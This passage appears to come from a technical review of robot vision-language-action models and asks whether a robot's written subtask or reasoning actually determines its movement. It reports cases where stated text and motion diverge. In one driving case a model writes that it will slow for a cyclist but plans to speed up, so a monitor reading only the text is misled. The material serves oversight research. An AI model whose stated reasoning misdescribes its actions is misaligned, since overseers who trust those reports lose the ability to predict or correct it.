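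In the second part, the robot moves. It starts from each of the 50 arrangements three times, for 150 runs in total: once with its own subtask, once with the same words entered by the tester, and once with the other dish named. The second condition checks whether entering text by hand has an effect by itself, a control that Trinh and colleagues say their experiment lacked over whole episodes. The tester also has to keep the new text in place until the gripper lifts something or 30 seconds have passed. When *SurgeCount* (2026) tested π0.5 on counting surgical sponges, the model rewrote its subtask before every chunk and changed it 18.2 times per trial on average, so it could overwrite a single swap within about a second.

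Someone who doesn't know which text the controller received then records the first dish the robot lifts. Suppose the robot lifts the dish in its own subtask in 47 of 50 runs, and does equally well when the tester enters the same words. The 50 swapped runs might come out in any of these ways:

| Lifts the newly named dish | Lifts the original dish | Lifts neither | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
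| 46 | 2 | 2 | The text decides which dish the arm goes to |
| 4 | 44 | 2 | The choice comes from the images or the prompt |
| 25 | 22 | 3 | The text competes with something else, such as which dish is nearer |
| 6 | 9 | 35 | The text affects the movement, but changing it disrupts the arm instead of redirecting it |

If the arm followed the edited phrase in 46 of 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 81% to 97%. That would be strong evidence that a person can redirect the arm by editing the phrase, at least between two dishes in plain view. It would not show that the text controls the grasp, the speed or the path, which the phrase doesn't mention.

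If the second outcome occurs, the tester should rerun the saved states with only the prompt changed, to "put the cup in the sink". If the action chunk then changes by more than rounding, the prompt affects the movement directly, even if the published equation implies otherwise. If it doesn't, the images are the likely source.

The two parts of the test could also give different results. An arm might turn towards the cup for the first second, which would give a high E on the saved states, and then drift back to the plate as new images come in. For someone who wants to edit a robot's subtask to stop it from picking up a knife, the result with the moving arm is the one to rely on.

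## Whether the controller obeys words that the scene does not suggest

Nobody seems to have swapped the subtask in π0.5, but its developers, Black and colleagues, tested whether the robot picks the object a user asks for. They put five objects in front of the robot in two kitchens absent from its training data and told it to move one, with commands like "put the scissors in the drawer". The scissors lay among tongs, a wooden spoon, a can opener and some mustard. Any of these could go in a drawer, so the robot could not tell from the image alone which one to move.

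The testers placed the requested object farther away than the other four. A robot that always took the nearest object would never be right, and one that guessed would be right about 20% of the time. The follow rate is how often the robot selected the requested object, and the success rate is how often it also put the object in the right place. A similar drawer test used kinds of object that the training data lacked: a funnel, a pill bottle, two sorts of lighter and safety goggles. Black and colleagues give these results for the full model and for versions trained on less data:

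| Training data | Follow rate, seen kinds | Success, seen kinds | Follow rate, unseen kinds | Success, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory recordings | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed-arm recordings from homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full model scores far above 20% in both tests. Nearly all its failures came from not selecting the right object, since it almost always finished the job once it had the right one. The higher score on unseen objects doesn't mean that novelty helps, because the figures for seen kinds also include trials at a sink, and Black and colleagues don't give the number of trials.

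The test doesn't fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of the layout, because the testers arranged the objects to suit each instruction. A robot that always went to the farthest object would have scored 100%. That behavior seems unlikely, but giving five different instructions for the same layout would have ruled it out.

How well the robot follows words depends heavily on its training data. When it was trained without the recordings of fixed arms in many homes, its follow rate for unseen objects fell to 33%, not far above guessing. In a separate comparison, the follow rate rose steadily as Black and colleagues increased the number of locations in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104.

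They don't say whether the subtask step was running. If it was, the planner had to turn the request into something like "pick up the scissors", and the controller had to act on that phrase. According to the published factorisation, that phrase was the only text the controller had to identify which of the five objects to take. If the step was off, the controller acted on the user's sentence directly. Either way, words determined where the arm went in most trials, which makes this the best published evidence that π0.5's controller can follow a phrase the scene doesn't suggest.

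Black and colleagues report that π0.5 followed instructions at a much higher rate than its predecessor, π0. But π0.5 did only slightly better than an improved π0 that trained on action tokens as well as continuous movements. The improved version had no subtask data and couldn't write subtasks. Most of the gain over π0 therefore didn't require learning to write subtasks, and Black and colleagues credit the action tokens for it.

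### How a robot learns to ignore its instruction

People usually record robot data by repeating one task in one place. Lian and colleagues point out that in such data, a cabinet nearly always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet". They trained a model without language on simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.7% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with language. With 50 trials on each of the 24 tasks, a gap that small could be due to chance.

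They explain the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(movement | images, instruction) = P(movement | images) × P(instruction | images, movement) / P(instruction | images).

The first factor on the right is what the robot would do from the scene alone. The fraction measures how much seeing the movement helps in guessing the instruction. If the instruction can already be guessed from the images, the fraction is close to 1, and the policy that best fits the training data does what the scene suggests.

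Suppose 100 recordings show a counter with a plate and a cup. The instruction is "pick up the plate" in 99 of them and "pick up the cup" in one. For the cup instruction and a reach towards the cup, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1 / 0.01 = 1. The ideal policy therefore follows the rare instruction every time, although a real network may not learn to from a single example. If all 100 recordings are about the plate, which is the zero-bit case from the discussion of shortcuts, the result is 0/0. The data then don't determine what the robot should do when someone asks for the cup, and a controller that goes to the plate has made no error that training could correct.

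Lian and colleagues go further and argue that standard models learn to act on images alone, but one of their own results counts against this as a general claim. They trained models on real recordings and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different. The model without language succeeded in almost no trials, while a model with language succeeded in 55.2%. The near-zero score is their main evidence that image-only shortcuts fail in new surroundings, and it is good evidence, but the model with language must have learned something from the words that the images didn't provide.

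### LangForce: training with and without the instruction

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, trains one network in two branches on the same recordings. The 64 special tokens described earlier come before the instruction in one branch and after it in the other.

In the first branch, the action network learns from the images alone which movements are likely in the scene. Lian and colleagues stop this branch's movement loss from updating the backbone so that the backbone doesn't learn the shortcut of predicting movements from the images alone. In the second branch, the action network learns the movement from both the images and the instruction.

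A third term is meant to reward movements that reveal the instruction:

R = log P(instruction | images, special tokens) − log P(instruction | images).

The training loss is then

0.7 × movement loss with the instruction + 0.3 × movement loss without it − 0.1 × R.

Only the second branch runs on the robot, so the method doesn't slow the robot down. The user gives the instruction, and Lian and colleagues describe no step in which the model writes a subtask.

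| Test | Same base model without LangForce | With LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, 4 simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real arm, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Real arm, one block in a familiar colour | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Real arm, one block in a new colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Adding the special tokens without the new training raised the SimplerEnv score only to 57.5%, so the training accounts for most of the gain. The vegetable result is also too large to attribute to chance. However, every row reports the number of completed tasks, and a robot can fail by dropping the right carrot as well as by going to the pepper. The tests also don't include a swapped instruction, which would show directly whether the arm follows the words. π0.5 itself placed 25 of 30 blocks in familiar colours and 7 of 30 in the new colour,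 about the same as LangForce.

LangForce's gains are clearer than the reason for them. The term R is supposed to measure what the movement adds to the images, but it uses the special tokens from the first branch, which attend only to the images and so in principle can't add any information about the instruction. Lian and colleagues also hold the second part of R fixed during training, so R only gives the model practice at predicting the instruction from the scene. This practice may help simply by keeping the backbone's language ability intact. In their examples, after robot training, the ordinary model answered a mathematics problem with gibberish, while the LangForce model still solved it.

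For the longer term, Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more recordings of ambiguous scenes, where a model needs the words to choose between tasks. They call this the more fundamental solution, but an expensive one when so much data already exists.

### CAST: inventing what the robot could have done instead

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, found a way to create such ambiguity without new recordings. Their diagnosis is much the same as Lian and colleagues', and their remedy is to give the same picture several instructions, each with its own movement. For a wheeled robot, they do this in five steps:

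1. Software cuts each recording where the robot turns and labels the pieces with simple commands such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. A small controller learns to carry out these commands. It follows them well because the software derived each label from the movement itself.
3. At each cut, a large vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes something else the robot could have done. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the proposal might be to go to the door on the left, with the simple command "turn left".
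4. The small controller computes a short movement for that command from the recorded image.
5. The final VLA trains on both the original movement and the invented one, each with its own instruction.

Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how much the instruction contributes:

I(movement; instruction | image) ≥ H(simple command | image) − H(simple command | instruction, image).

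Suppose an image comes with "turn left" and "turn right" equally often, and the full instruction always determines which is correct. The right-hand side is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With only the original recording, it would be 0 bits.

Human judges rated only about 70% of the invented instructions correct, and a common fault was a movement that would probably have ended in a collision. The images also stop where the invented movement begins, so the model gets no images of where it leads. Even so, in 27 navigation tasks on real robots, such as moving along a wall, the VLA trained this way outperformed a standard one by 27%. Glossop and colleagues also describe the improvement as roughly a doubling, which would fit a rise from about 27% to about 54%.

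Their test with a robot arm is closer to the example of the plate and the cup. The new training doubled the success rate across six tasks with ten trials each, all with extra objects on the table. When there were several plausible places to put something, such as a pot and a cloth, the standard model often wavered between them. Without the extra objects, the two models did about equally well, so a robot can seem to follow instructions when the scene offers only one option.

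The finished VLA goes straight from the user's instruction to the movement, with no subtask step. Subtasks such as "move the corn to the plate" are used only to prepare the arm's training data. Glossop and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model choose simple commands for the small controller while the wheeled robot was moving. This did poorly on all the navigation tasks, although the small controller follows its commands well, partly because the vision-language model couldn't predict the result of a command before the robot carried it out.

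### Swapped, blank and meaningless instructions

Several groups have used LIBERO to test what an ordinary model, with neither remedy, does when the instruction contradicts the scene. The result depends largely on how many tasks each scene had in training.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the target object's name in instructions from the Object part, where each scene has one task. π0.5 and three other models still went to the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Models behave differently in the Goal part, where ten tasks share a scene. When OpenVLA-OFT, another widely used VLA, was given the instruction for a different task in that scene, it completed that task in 97% of episodes.

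On the Goal part, π0.5 completed the intended task in 11.4% of episodes when the instruction was blank. Given an empty or meaningless instruction, both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carried out one default task rather than stopping or choosing at random. That task would be the intended one about a tenth of the time.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) covers the same two models and includes a direct conflict for π0.5. The testers kept the starting scene and swapped in the instruction for another task that the scene allowed. The results were:

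| What π0.5 did after the swap | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Completed the task in the new instruction | 28% |
| Completed the scene's usual task | 30% |
| Completed neither | 42% |

π0.5 was not ignoring the words here, or it would have completed the usual task far more often. Unreadable instructions also lowered its success rate, to between 62% and 72%, while OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 97% to 100%. For π0.5, a contradictory instruction disrupted the usual movement more often than it produced the new one. Someone who changed the text to redirect this robot would succeed in fewer than a third of attempts, and the most common outcome would be a robot that finished neither task.

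A model that ignores the words may also ignore what the camera currently shows. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and the arm moved almost exactly as before. It then removed the salad dressing from the scene, and the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. The arm seems to have followed a movement memorised for that layout.

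One successful swap doesn't show that the words control the movement in general. *LA4VLA* (2026) compared "move upward to approach the target" with "move downward to approach the target". With the image that belonged to the task, the model's two paths went in the correct directions. When the testers replaced or removed the image, the paths were no longer clearly separate. The model had learned to use the words only together with a familiar image. Testing "plate" against "cup" on a familiar counter could likewise make a controller seem to follow words more generally than it does.

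In all these experiments, the testers changed the instruction given to the model, not a subtask that the model had written. The original public release of π0.5 acts directly on the user's instruction, so the subtask step was probably not running in the LIBERO tests. Those tests therefore concern how the controller responds to language, and they usually used a π0.5 that had been trained further on LIBERO. That training helps explain why π0.5 selects an unseen object on request in 94% of trials in a new kitchen but goes to the wrong object in most trials of a simulated test. The home recordings cover many rooms with several things to pick up, while the Object part of LIBERO pairs each scene with one instruction.

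### What obedience to a user implies for the subtask text

In π0.5, the subtask replaces the user's instruction in the controller's input. If the controller can find the scissors when a user asks for them, it can presumably also find them when the planner writes "pick up the scissors". The kitchen test is therefore good evidence that the subtask text can direct the arm when several objects are equally suitable. It is weaker evidence for cases where the scene strongly suggests something else, because the requested object's only disadvantage in the test was its distance.

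A subtask that the model writes itself rarely conflicts with what the scene suggests, because the planner chooses it from nearly the same images that the controller receives. A controller that ignores the text can therefore still carry out the subtask most of the time. The waypoint version of π0.5 likewise performed just as well after testers erased its planned endpoints.

The text and the scene are more likely to diverge in three situations. The user may want something unusual, such as leaving the nearest plate where it is. The planner may make a mistake, such as naming a fork that isn't there. Or a person may overwrite the subtask to stop the robot from picking up a knife. A controller that follows the scene will do the wrong thing in the first and third cases. In the second, following the text causes the problem, and relying partly on the images could help the robot recover.

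Further training can change how the controller behaves in all three. Suppose a company trains π0.5 on a few hundred recordings of one chore in one kitchen, always with the plate first. The success rate may well improve, but the controller could stop using the planner's phrase "pick up the plate" and still pick up the plate. The company would find out only by asking for the cup, so it should repeat a test like the one with five objects after every round of training.

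## Whether the stated subtask and the motion agree in ordinary running

Most recordings of a working robot come from ordinary use, where nobody has changed the subtask text. Each recording pairs a phrase with the movement that followed, so it's easy to count how often the two match, but harder to interpret the count.

Suppose the kitchen robot writes "pick up the plate" and lifts the plate. As with the two robots compared earlier, the phrase may have directed the arm, or the planner and the controller may both have picked the nearest dish. If the robot instead lifts the cup, that single recording shows that the phrase did not determine which dish the arm took that time, and that a person relying on the phrase would have been misled. It doesn't show why, since the controller may have ignored the word, mistaken the cup for a plate, or never learned the difference.

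The stated subtask can't be trusted unless the motion agrees with it, but frequent agreement is weak evidence that the text steers the arm. Suppose the planner names the nearest dish in 95 of 100 reaches. A controller that ignores the text and always takes the nearest dish will agree with it 95% of the time. Someone who watches 30 reaches has about a one in five chance (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21) of seeing no disagreement.

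Only the other five reaches can distinguish this controller from one that follows the text, and even they can mislead. If the planner names the cup because a heavy pan is sitting on the plate, the controller can see the pan too, and could reach for the cup without using the text. Still, the most useful recordings are those in which the text and the scene point to different movements.

### Correct plans and wrong movements

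Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, looked for disagreements in a simulated robot arm. They define a gap between plan and action as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the movements that follow it. Their score for a movement is

R(future observations, written step),

which is high if the observations show that the robot achieved the step.

This definition covers two different kinds of failure. In one of the paper's examples, the text specifies the soup, but the gripper closes on the cream cheese. A gripper that goes to the soup and drops it would also count, even though the arm was following the text. Only the first failure suggests that something other than the text determined the target.

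Wu and colleagues trained π0 to write a plan and act on it. The plan lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done and the next step. The controller receives the plan along with the images, the robot's state and the user's instruction, so this design is closer to π∗0.6 than to π0.5.

When trained and tested only on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, the model wrote the correct text 100% of the time, and the robot succeeded in 92% of trials. Most of the failures therefore came from the movements. The successes are only weak evidence that the movements depended on the text, because the task can usually be identified from the image alone.

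A second set of tasks better separates the effect of the text from that of the scene. The robot starts in a familiar scene but has to combine familiar steps in a new way. For example, it may have practised putting the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket, and now has to put in the soup and the butter. A model trained on the full set of LIBERO tasks succeeded in 89% of trials on the familiar tasks and 38% on the new combinations. A version that wrote no plans succeeded in 16% of trials on the new combinations.

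So learning to write plans seems to help when the scene suggests a different task, though some of the benefit may come from the training itself, as in the earlier experiments on reasoning. Wu and colleagues think the model usually plans the new combinations correctly but then fails to carry out the plan. That is plausible, but their figure of 100% correct text covers only familiar tasks.

### Sampling movements until one matches the text

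To reduce the gap, Wu and colleagues leave the model as it is and filter its movements with a method they call SEAL. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate movements, each in its own copy of the simulator, and continues each one until it is ready to write again.
3. As each candidate finishes, GPT-4o compares images from the start and the end and judges whether the robot achieved the step.
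4. The robot carries out the first candidate that GPT-4o approves.

The results below are for the model trained on the full set of tasks, with 50 trials per task:

| Test | Plan without filtering | Plan with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or exchanged | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
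| New combinations of steps | 38% | 53% |

All ten candidates start from the same image, robot state, instruction and text, so if some achieve the step and others don't, the text can't have determined the outcome. In the test with a new background and camera angle, without filtering, the model that wrote plans did no better than the model that wrote none (25% against 28%). A written plan was therefore little use there until something checked the movement against it.

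Filtering makes the motion match the text more often, but it doesn't make the controller use the text. If a controller ignored the phrase "pick up the plate" and chose at random among four dishes, the chance that at least one of ten candidate movements lifted the plate would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A filter with a perfect judge would then make the robot's motion match its text about 94% of the time, even though the phrase had no effect on how the controller computed any of the ten movements.

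If the controller always went to the same wrong dish, ten samples would be no better than one. Something like this may have happened with the model trained on only ten tasks. When asked for the soup and the butter, it succeeded in 2% of trials without filtering and 0% with it. After training on the full set, it succeeded at the same request in 42% of trials without filtering and 60% with it. The broader training seems to have led the controller to produce the right movement in some samples, so that filtering could select it.

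Some of the improvement may also come from having more attempts. The robot is tested in the same simulator that predicts the outcomes, so it can fail a step nine times and keep the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues compared SEAL with another method of choosing between candidates, but that method scores short pieces of movement with a learned estimate of their value. A closer comparison would have given GPT-4o the same ten outcomes and asked only whether they advanced the user's task, without showing it the written step.

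A real robot can't try a grasp in ten copies of the kitchen, so it would need either a learned model that predicts the effects of its movements or a detailed digital copy of the room. GPT-4o also takes 7 to 10 seconds to answer, though running the checks in the background hides much of the delay. It sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object. SEAL shows well how much a mismatch between subtask and motion reduces success, but it is still some way from being a safeguard for a household robot.

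### Agreement from one second to the next

Wu and colleagues judge the movement after the step is over, which may be too late for a person standing next to the robot. However, *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) points out that a step of written reasoning may be only weakly connected to the action needed at a given moment. During the first second of "pick up the plate", the arm may only rise from the counter, which would suit "pick up the cup" just as well, so a check on that second alone would be very unlikely to find a mismatch.

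More specific text allows a closer check. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, trained a model to write numbers for the arm's next movement, its rotation, the state of the gripper and the point in the image that the gripper should reach. The controller then computes a chunk of eight actions, which is short enough to compare directly with those numbers.

After ordinary training, the robot's movement differed from the written movement by 0.40 cm on average, but the gripper matched the text only 69.8% of the time, even though whether a gripper should be open or closed is about the simplest thing a text can specify.

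Zhang and colleagues then improved the match without retraining the network that computes the actions. As in π0.5, the movement depends on the random starting noise, and some noise leads to a better match, so they trained a small additional network to choose it. For each example, this network tried eight choices of noise and received a higher reward when the movement fitted the written numbers and when the predicted images showed the gripper reaching the written point.

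| | Ordinary training | After training the choice of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in position | 0.40 cm | 0.17 cm |
| Gripper matches the text | 69.8% | 91.8% |
| Success on VLABench (simulated) | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| Success on RoboCasa (simulated) | 73.5% | 75.5% |

Agreement between the stated subtask and the motion improved far more than the success rate did. Many of the earlier mismatches must have been harmless, or the robot must have corrected them in later chunks. The success rate is therefore a poor indicator of whether the subtask and the motion agree.

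The small network receives both the text and the image when it chooses the noise, so the text has a second route to the movement, but the network could learn much of what it needs from the image. A different test gives better evidence that the text has an effect. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the text whenever the model wrote something wrong, and in a flower-arranging task this raised success from 24% to 52% without the noise training and from 26% to 66% with it. So the text affected the movement even before Zhang and colleagues trained for agreement. It is less certain that the training strengthened this effect, because 50 trials per task are too few to distinguish a gain of 28 points from one of 40.

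These results don't transfer directly to a subtask like "pick up the plate", which contains no distances or gripper commands to check. Zhang and colleagues leave subgoals and longer plans to future work.

### Changing the words to fit the motion

Changing what the planner writes can also reduce disagreement. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, published in April 2026, does this for an arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. The planner and the controller are separate models. The controller trains on subtasks that people wrote to describe recorded movements, such as "move the green circle near to the green star", but it receives the planner's text when the system runs.

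In training, then, the controller only gets text that fits the movement, never a step that names the wrong block or is phrased oddly. π0.5 has a similar shift between training and use, because its controller learned from human labels but has to act on subtasks the model writes itself.

To make the text and movements agree, the researchers trained a scoring model on the human descriptions. It converts a description into one list of numbers and an image with its movement into another, and learns to make the two lists similar when the description matches the image and movement. The system then produces several pairs of text and movement for the same situation, and the scoring model picks the best and worst pairs. Further training makes the planner more likely to write the text from the best pair, while the controller stays the same.

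This could make the text and the motion agree more often without making the robot easier to redirect. If the kitchen robot's arm always goes to the nearest dish, the planner can raise its score by learning to name the nearest dish. A person reading the text could then predict the movement better, but someone who typed "pick up the cup" would have no more control than before.

The experiments don't show whether this happened, because they never measure how often the text matches the movement. They compare the text with human descriptions and the movement with recordings:

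| | Word overlap with human descriptions (BLEU) | Average error in movement |
|---|---|---|
| Controller given the human descriptions | not applicable | 0.158 |
| Planner's text, ordinary training | 0.111 | 0.164 |
| Planner's text, after the alignment training | 0.063 | 0.163 |

BLEU runs from 0 to 1, so even the ordinary planner's subtasks rarely matched the wording of the human descriptions. Some were presumably good alternatives, since blocks can be moved in many orders. A controller that followed a different subtask should push a different block, and its movement should then be much further from the recording, but the error barely changed.

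The result may mean that the controller made little use of the text, or that it was too inaccurate for the text to matter. Even with the human descriptions, the cosine similarity between its movements and the recorded ones was about −0.03, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means their directions are unrelated. With a controller this inaccurate, the comparison can't distinguish a good subtask from a bad one.

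### Driving models that write one thing and do another

The largest measurements of agreement come from driving, where the text is several sentences long instead of a short subtask. Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, one trained to imitate and one also trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. Separately, the team measured how close each version's planned path was to a human driver's.

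The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer text. But paths also improved when both texts were equally wrong about the scene, and in some cases where the older text was better, so better driving did not guarantee better reasoning.

This doesn't show that the text had no effect. A path can become more accurate while the text stays the same, because "slow down for the cyclist" doesn't specify exactly how to brake. The comparison also relies on one annotator and divides 200 scenes into several small groups. Foutter and colleagues call the connection inconclusive.

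They then built Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that performs the five consistency checks described earlier. They trained it on 40,000 examples, a quarter of which were the driving model's own outputs. To create faulty examples, they used software to swap parts between two records or had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite one part to contradict another. Gemini also labelled every example as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent examples equally, was 87%.

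Foutter and colleagues then used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward in training, alongside a reward for accurate paths. They tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

| Training | Passes all five checks | Justification fits decision | Decision fits path | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
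| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching a reference answer | 57.5% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The reported improvements in faithfulness of 4% and 18% are in percentage points, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. These gains came with a path error about 4% larger than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths.

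Before the consistency training, the model's written justification matched its written decision 95% of the time, but the decision matched the path only 60% of the time. A reader who judged the model by the consistency of its text would have trusted it far too much. The decision, a label such as "turn right", is the part most like a robot's subtask, and even after the training it failed to match the path in more than one scene in six.

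The 4-point lead calls for some caution because Gemini supplied both the labels for Pinocchio and the final scores, so a model trained to score well with Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. The 18-point difference is harder to explain this way because it is so large, and the biggest gains over the reference-answer model are in the checks that involve the path, where Gemini's judgments matched people's well.

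### When a hazard appears in the picture

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane, to each of 66 German scenes. The model generated its own text for each altered image. The researchers then used Gemini to judge whether the text identified the hazard, whether the path was a sensible response to it, and whether the text and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

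The model trained with Pinocchio passed the last test in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The claim that it responded 1.6 times as well comes from these two rates. They correspond to about five scenes and three scenes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When a cyclist was added to the road, the model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but then steered without braking. In both cases the text described an appropriate reaction to the danger, so a monitor that read only the text would have reported a safe response.

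The opposite mismatch also occurred. The Pinocchio-trained model's path reacted sensibly in 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8%), but its text clearly identified the hazard in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least nine scenes, the path reacted to a hazard that the text did not clearly identify. This would be expected if the image can affect the path directly, but it isn't proof. The text may have changed in a vaguer way that still influenced the path, and Gemini may have mistaken random variation for a reaction.

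In the kitchen, the same mismatch could be desirable. If someone reaches across the counter while the stated subtask is "pick up the plate", the arm should stop without waiting for a new subtask.

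## How systems with a separate planner and controller compare

Two months before π0.5, Physical Intelligence published *Hi Robot*, which uses one network to write commands and another to carry them out. Both start as copies of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 also builds on. The planner receives the camera images and the user's request and writes a command such as "pick up one slice of bread". The controller, π0, receives the images, the robot's state and the command, but not the request. The planner and controller take nearly the same inputs as the two factors in π0.5's published factorisation, but each has its own weights.

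The planner writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user says something. It can also write a reply to the user. Software reads the reply aloud and deletes it before sending the command to the controller.

The training data came from recordings of people operating robots. The developers cut these into skills of one to three seconds, each with a short label. A larger vision-language model then received an image with its label and generated a user request that could have led to that skill. For the label "pick up the lettuce", the request might be "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The planner learned to turn the request into the label. When trained without these generated requests, it wrote commands that suited the scene but ignored what the user had ruled out, such as pickles.

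The developers tested the robots on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries. Each method had 20 trials per task, scored by an evaluator who didn't know which method was running. The trained planner's instruction accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than that of GPT-4o writing commands for the same controller. GPT-4o often lost track of what was happening once the arms were moving, and one of its commands was to pick up a "bermuda triangle".

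Instruction accuracy is the share of commands that fit both the request and the scene, so it measures the planner's commands and not whether the arms carried them out. A robot without a planner produces no commands to score, so the evaluator had to guess from its movements which subtask the robot was attempting.

The developers also trained π0 directly on the invented requests, with no planner. When asked to clear away only the yellowish things, this version often cleared everything, and the version with a planner did better. This result supports writing a command before moving, but it doesn't show that the planner needs its own weights, because the version without a planner never wrote a command.

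Hi Robot uses separate models for planning and control, but it states that this separation "is not fundamental to this design" and suggests combining them into one network. The two roles would then differ only in how the network is run. π0.5 is built this way.

### Changing one part of a two-model robot at a time

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built a two-model system and varied its parts separately. They used a Gemini model as the planner and a version of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA, as the controller. They tested the system on a simulated two-armed robot with 15 tabletop tasks in three groups. Short tasks needed one skill, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and long tasks needed several. Reasoning tasks required the robot to interpret a request like "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each task had 200 trials.

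In the standard version, the planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on, meaning that it reasons internally before it answers. The controller had 3 billion parameters and received a new command every 8 seconds. The other rows below each change one thing:

| Version | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner: Flash without thinking | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
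| Planner: Flash-Lite, a smaller model, without thinking | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite with thinking | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Planner: Pro, a larger model, with thinking | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Controller: 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| Controller: 1 billion, trained further in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| New command when a success detector reports the last one done | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
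| New command after a time the planner estimates | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

Thinking raised every score. On reasoning tasks it added 16.7 points for Flash-Lite but only 0.8 for Flash, which is within the margin of error. The planner's size mattered little. With thinking on, the small Flash-Lite did at least as well as the large Pro in all three groups. Hu and colleagues suggest that these tasks don't require a large model's extra knowledge, but that operating an unfamiliar coffee machine might.

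The controller's size mattered more. Increasing it from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters added 6 to 12 points. The worst result came from a controller given extra training in the simulator Hu and colleagues used for the tests. Its success rate on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to the controller becoming worse at following commands, including slightly reworded ones, though they didn't measure this ability separately.

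A second experiment supports their explanation. Hu and colleagues used π0.5 as the controller in LIBERO, with commands from a separate planner, Qwen3-VL. Training π0.5 further on a single instruction cut the success rate from 73.3% to 32.0%. The planner was unaffected by this training and could write the same commands as before, but the controller responded to them less. Having a separate planner therefore did not protect the robot from the effects of narrow training. (Planner size again made no clear difference: the versions with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3%.)

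Using a success detector to decide when to return control to the planner worked best on long and reasoning tasks, but was about a point worse than a fixed interval on short ones. The detector used simulator data on which objects were touching, which was an unusual advantage. Performance did not drop when Hu and colleagues made 10% of its outputs wrong. At higher error rates, false reports of success hurt performance most, because they made the planner move on too early. For a robot without a detector, the researchers recommend issuing a new command every 4 to 8 seconds.

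They then combined the best options and compared the result with a simpler two-model system and with a controller that received the user's request directly:

| | Short | Long | Reasoning | Real robot: fruit on the right plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| No planner | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |

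The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, where the request was already a command that the controller could follow. On the other tasks, both planners helped a lot. The best combination used contact information from the simulator in the first three columns. On the real robot it had only what a model could extract from the camera images, but it still came first. As with Hi Robot, though, this compares planning with not planning. Hu and colleagues did not test a single network that both plans and controls the robot.

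In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the learned controller with a script that picked out the verb and nouns in each command, carried it out almost perfectly, and did nothing if it couldn't parse the sentence. The robot succeeded in about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks with the full planner, but success could fall to nearly zero when the planner lacked the scene description or the memory. The result depended almost entirely on the planner because the script never substituted a sensible movement of its own for a bad command.

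### A controller that writes its own steps

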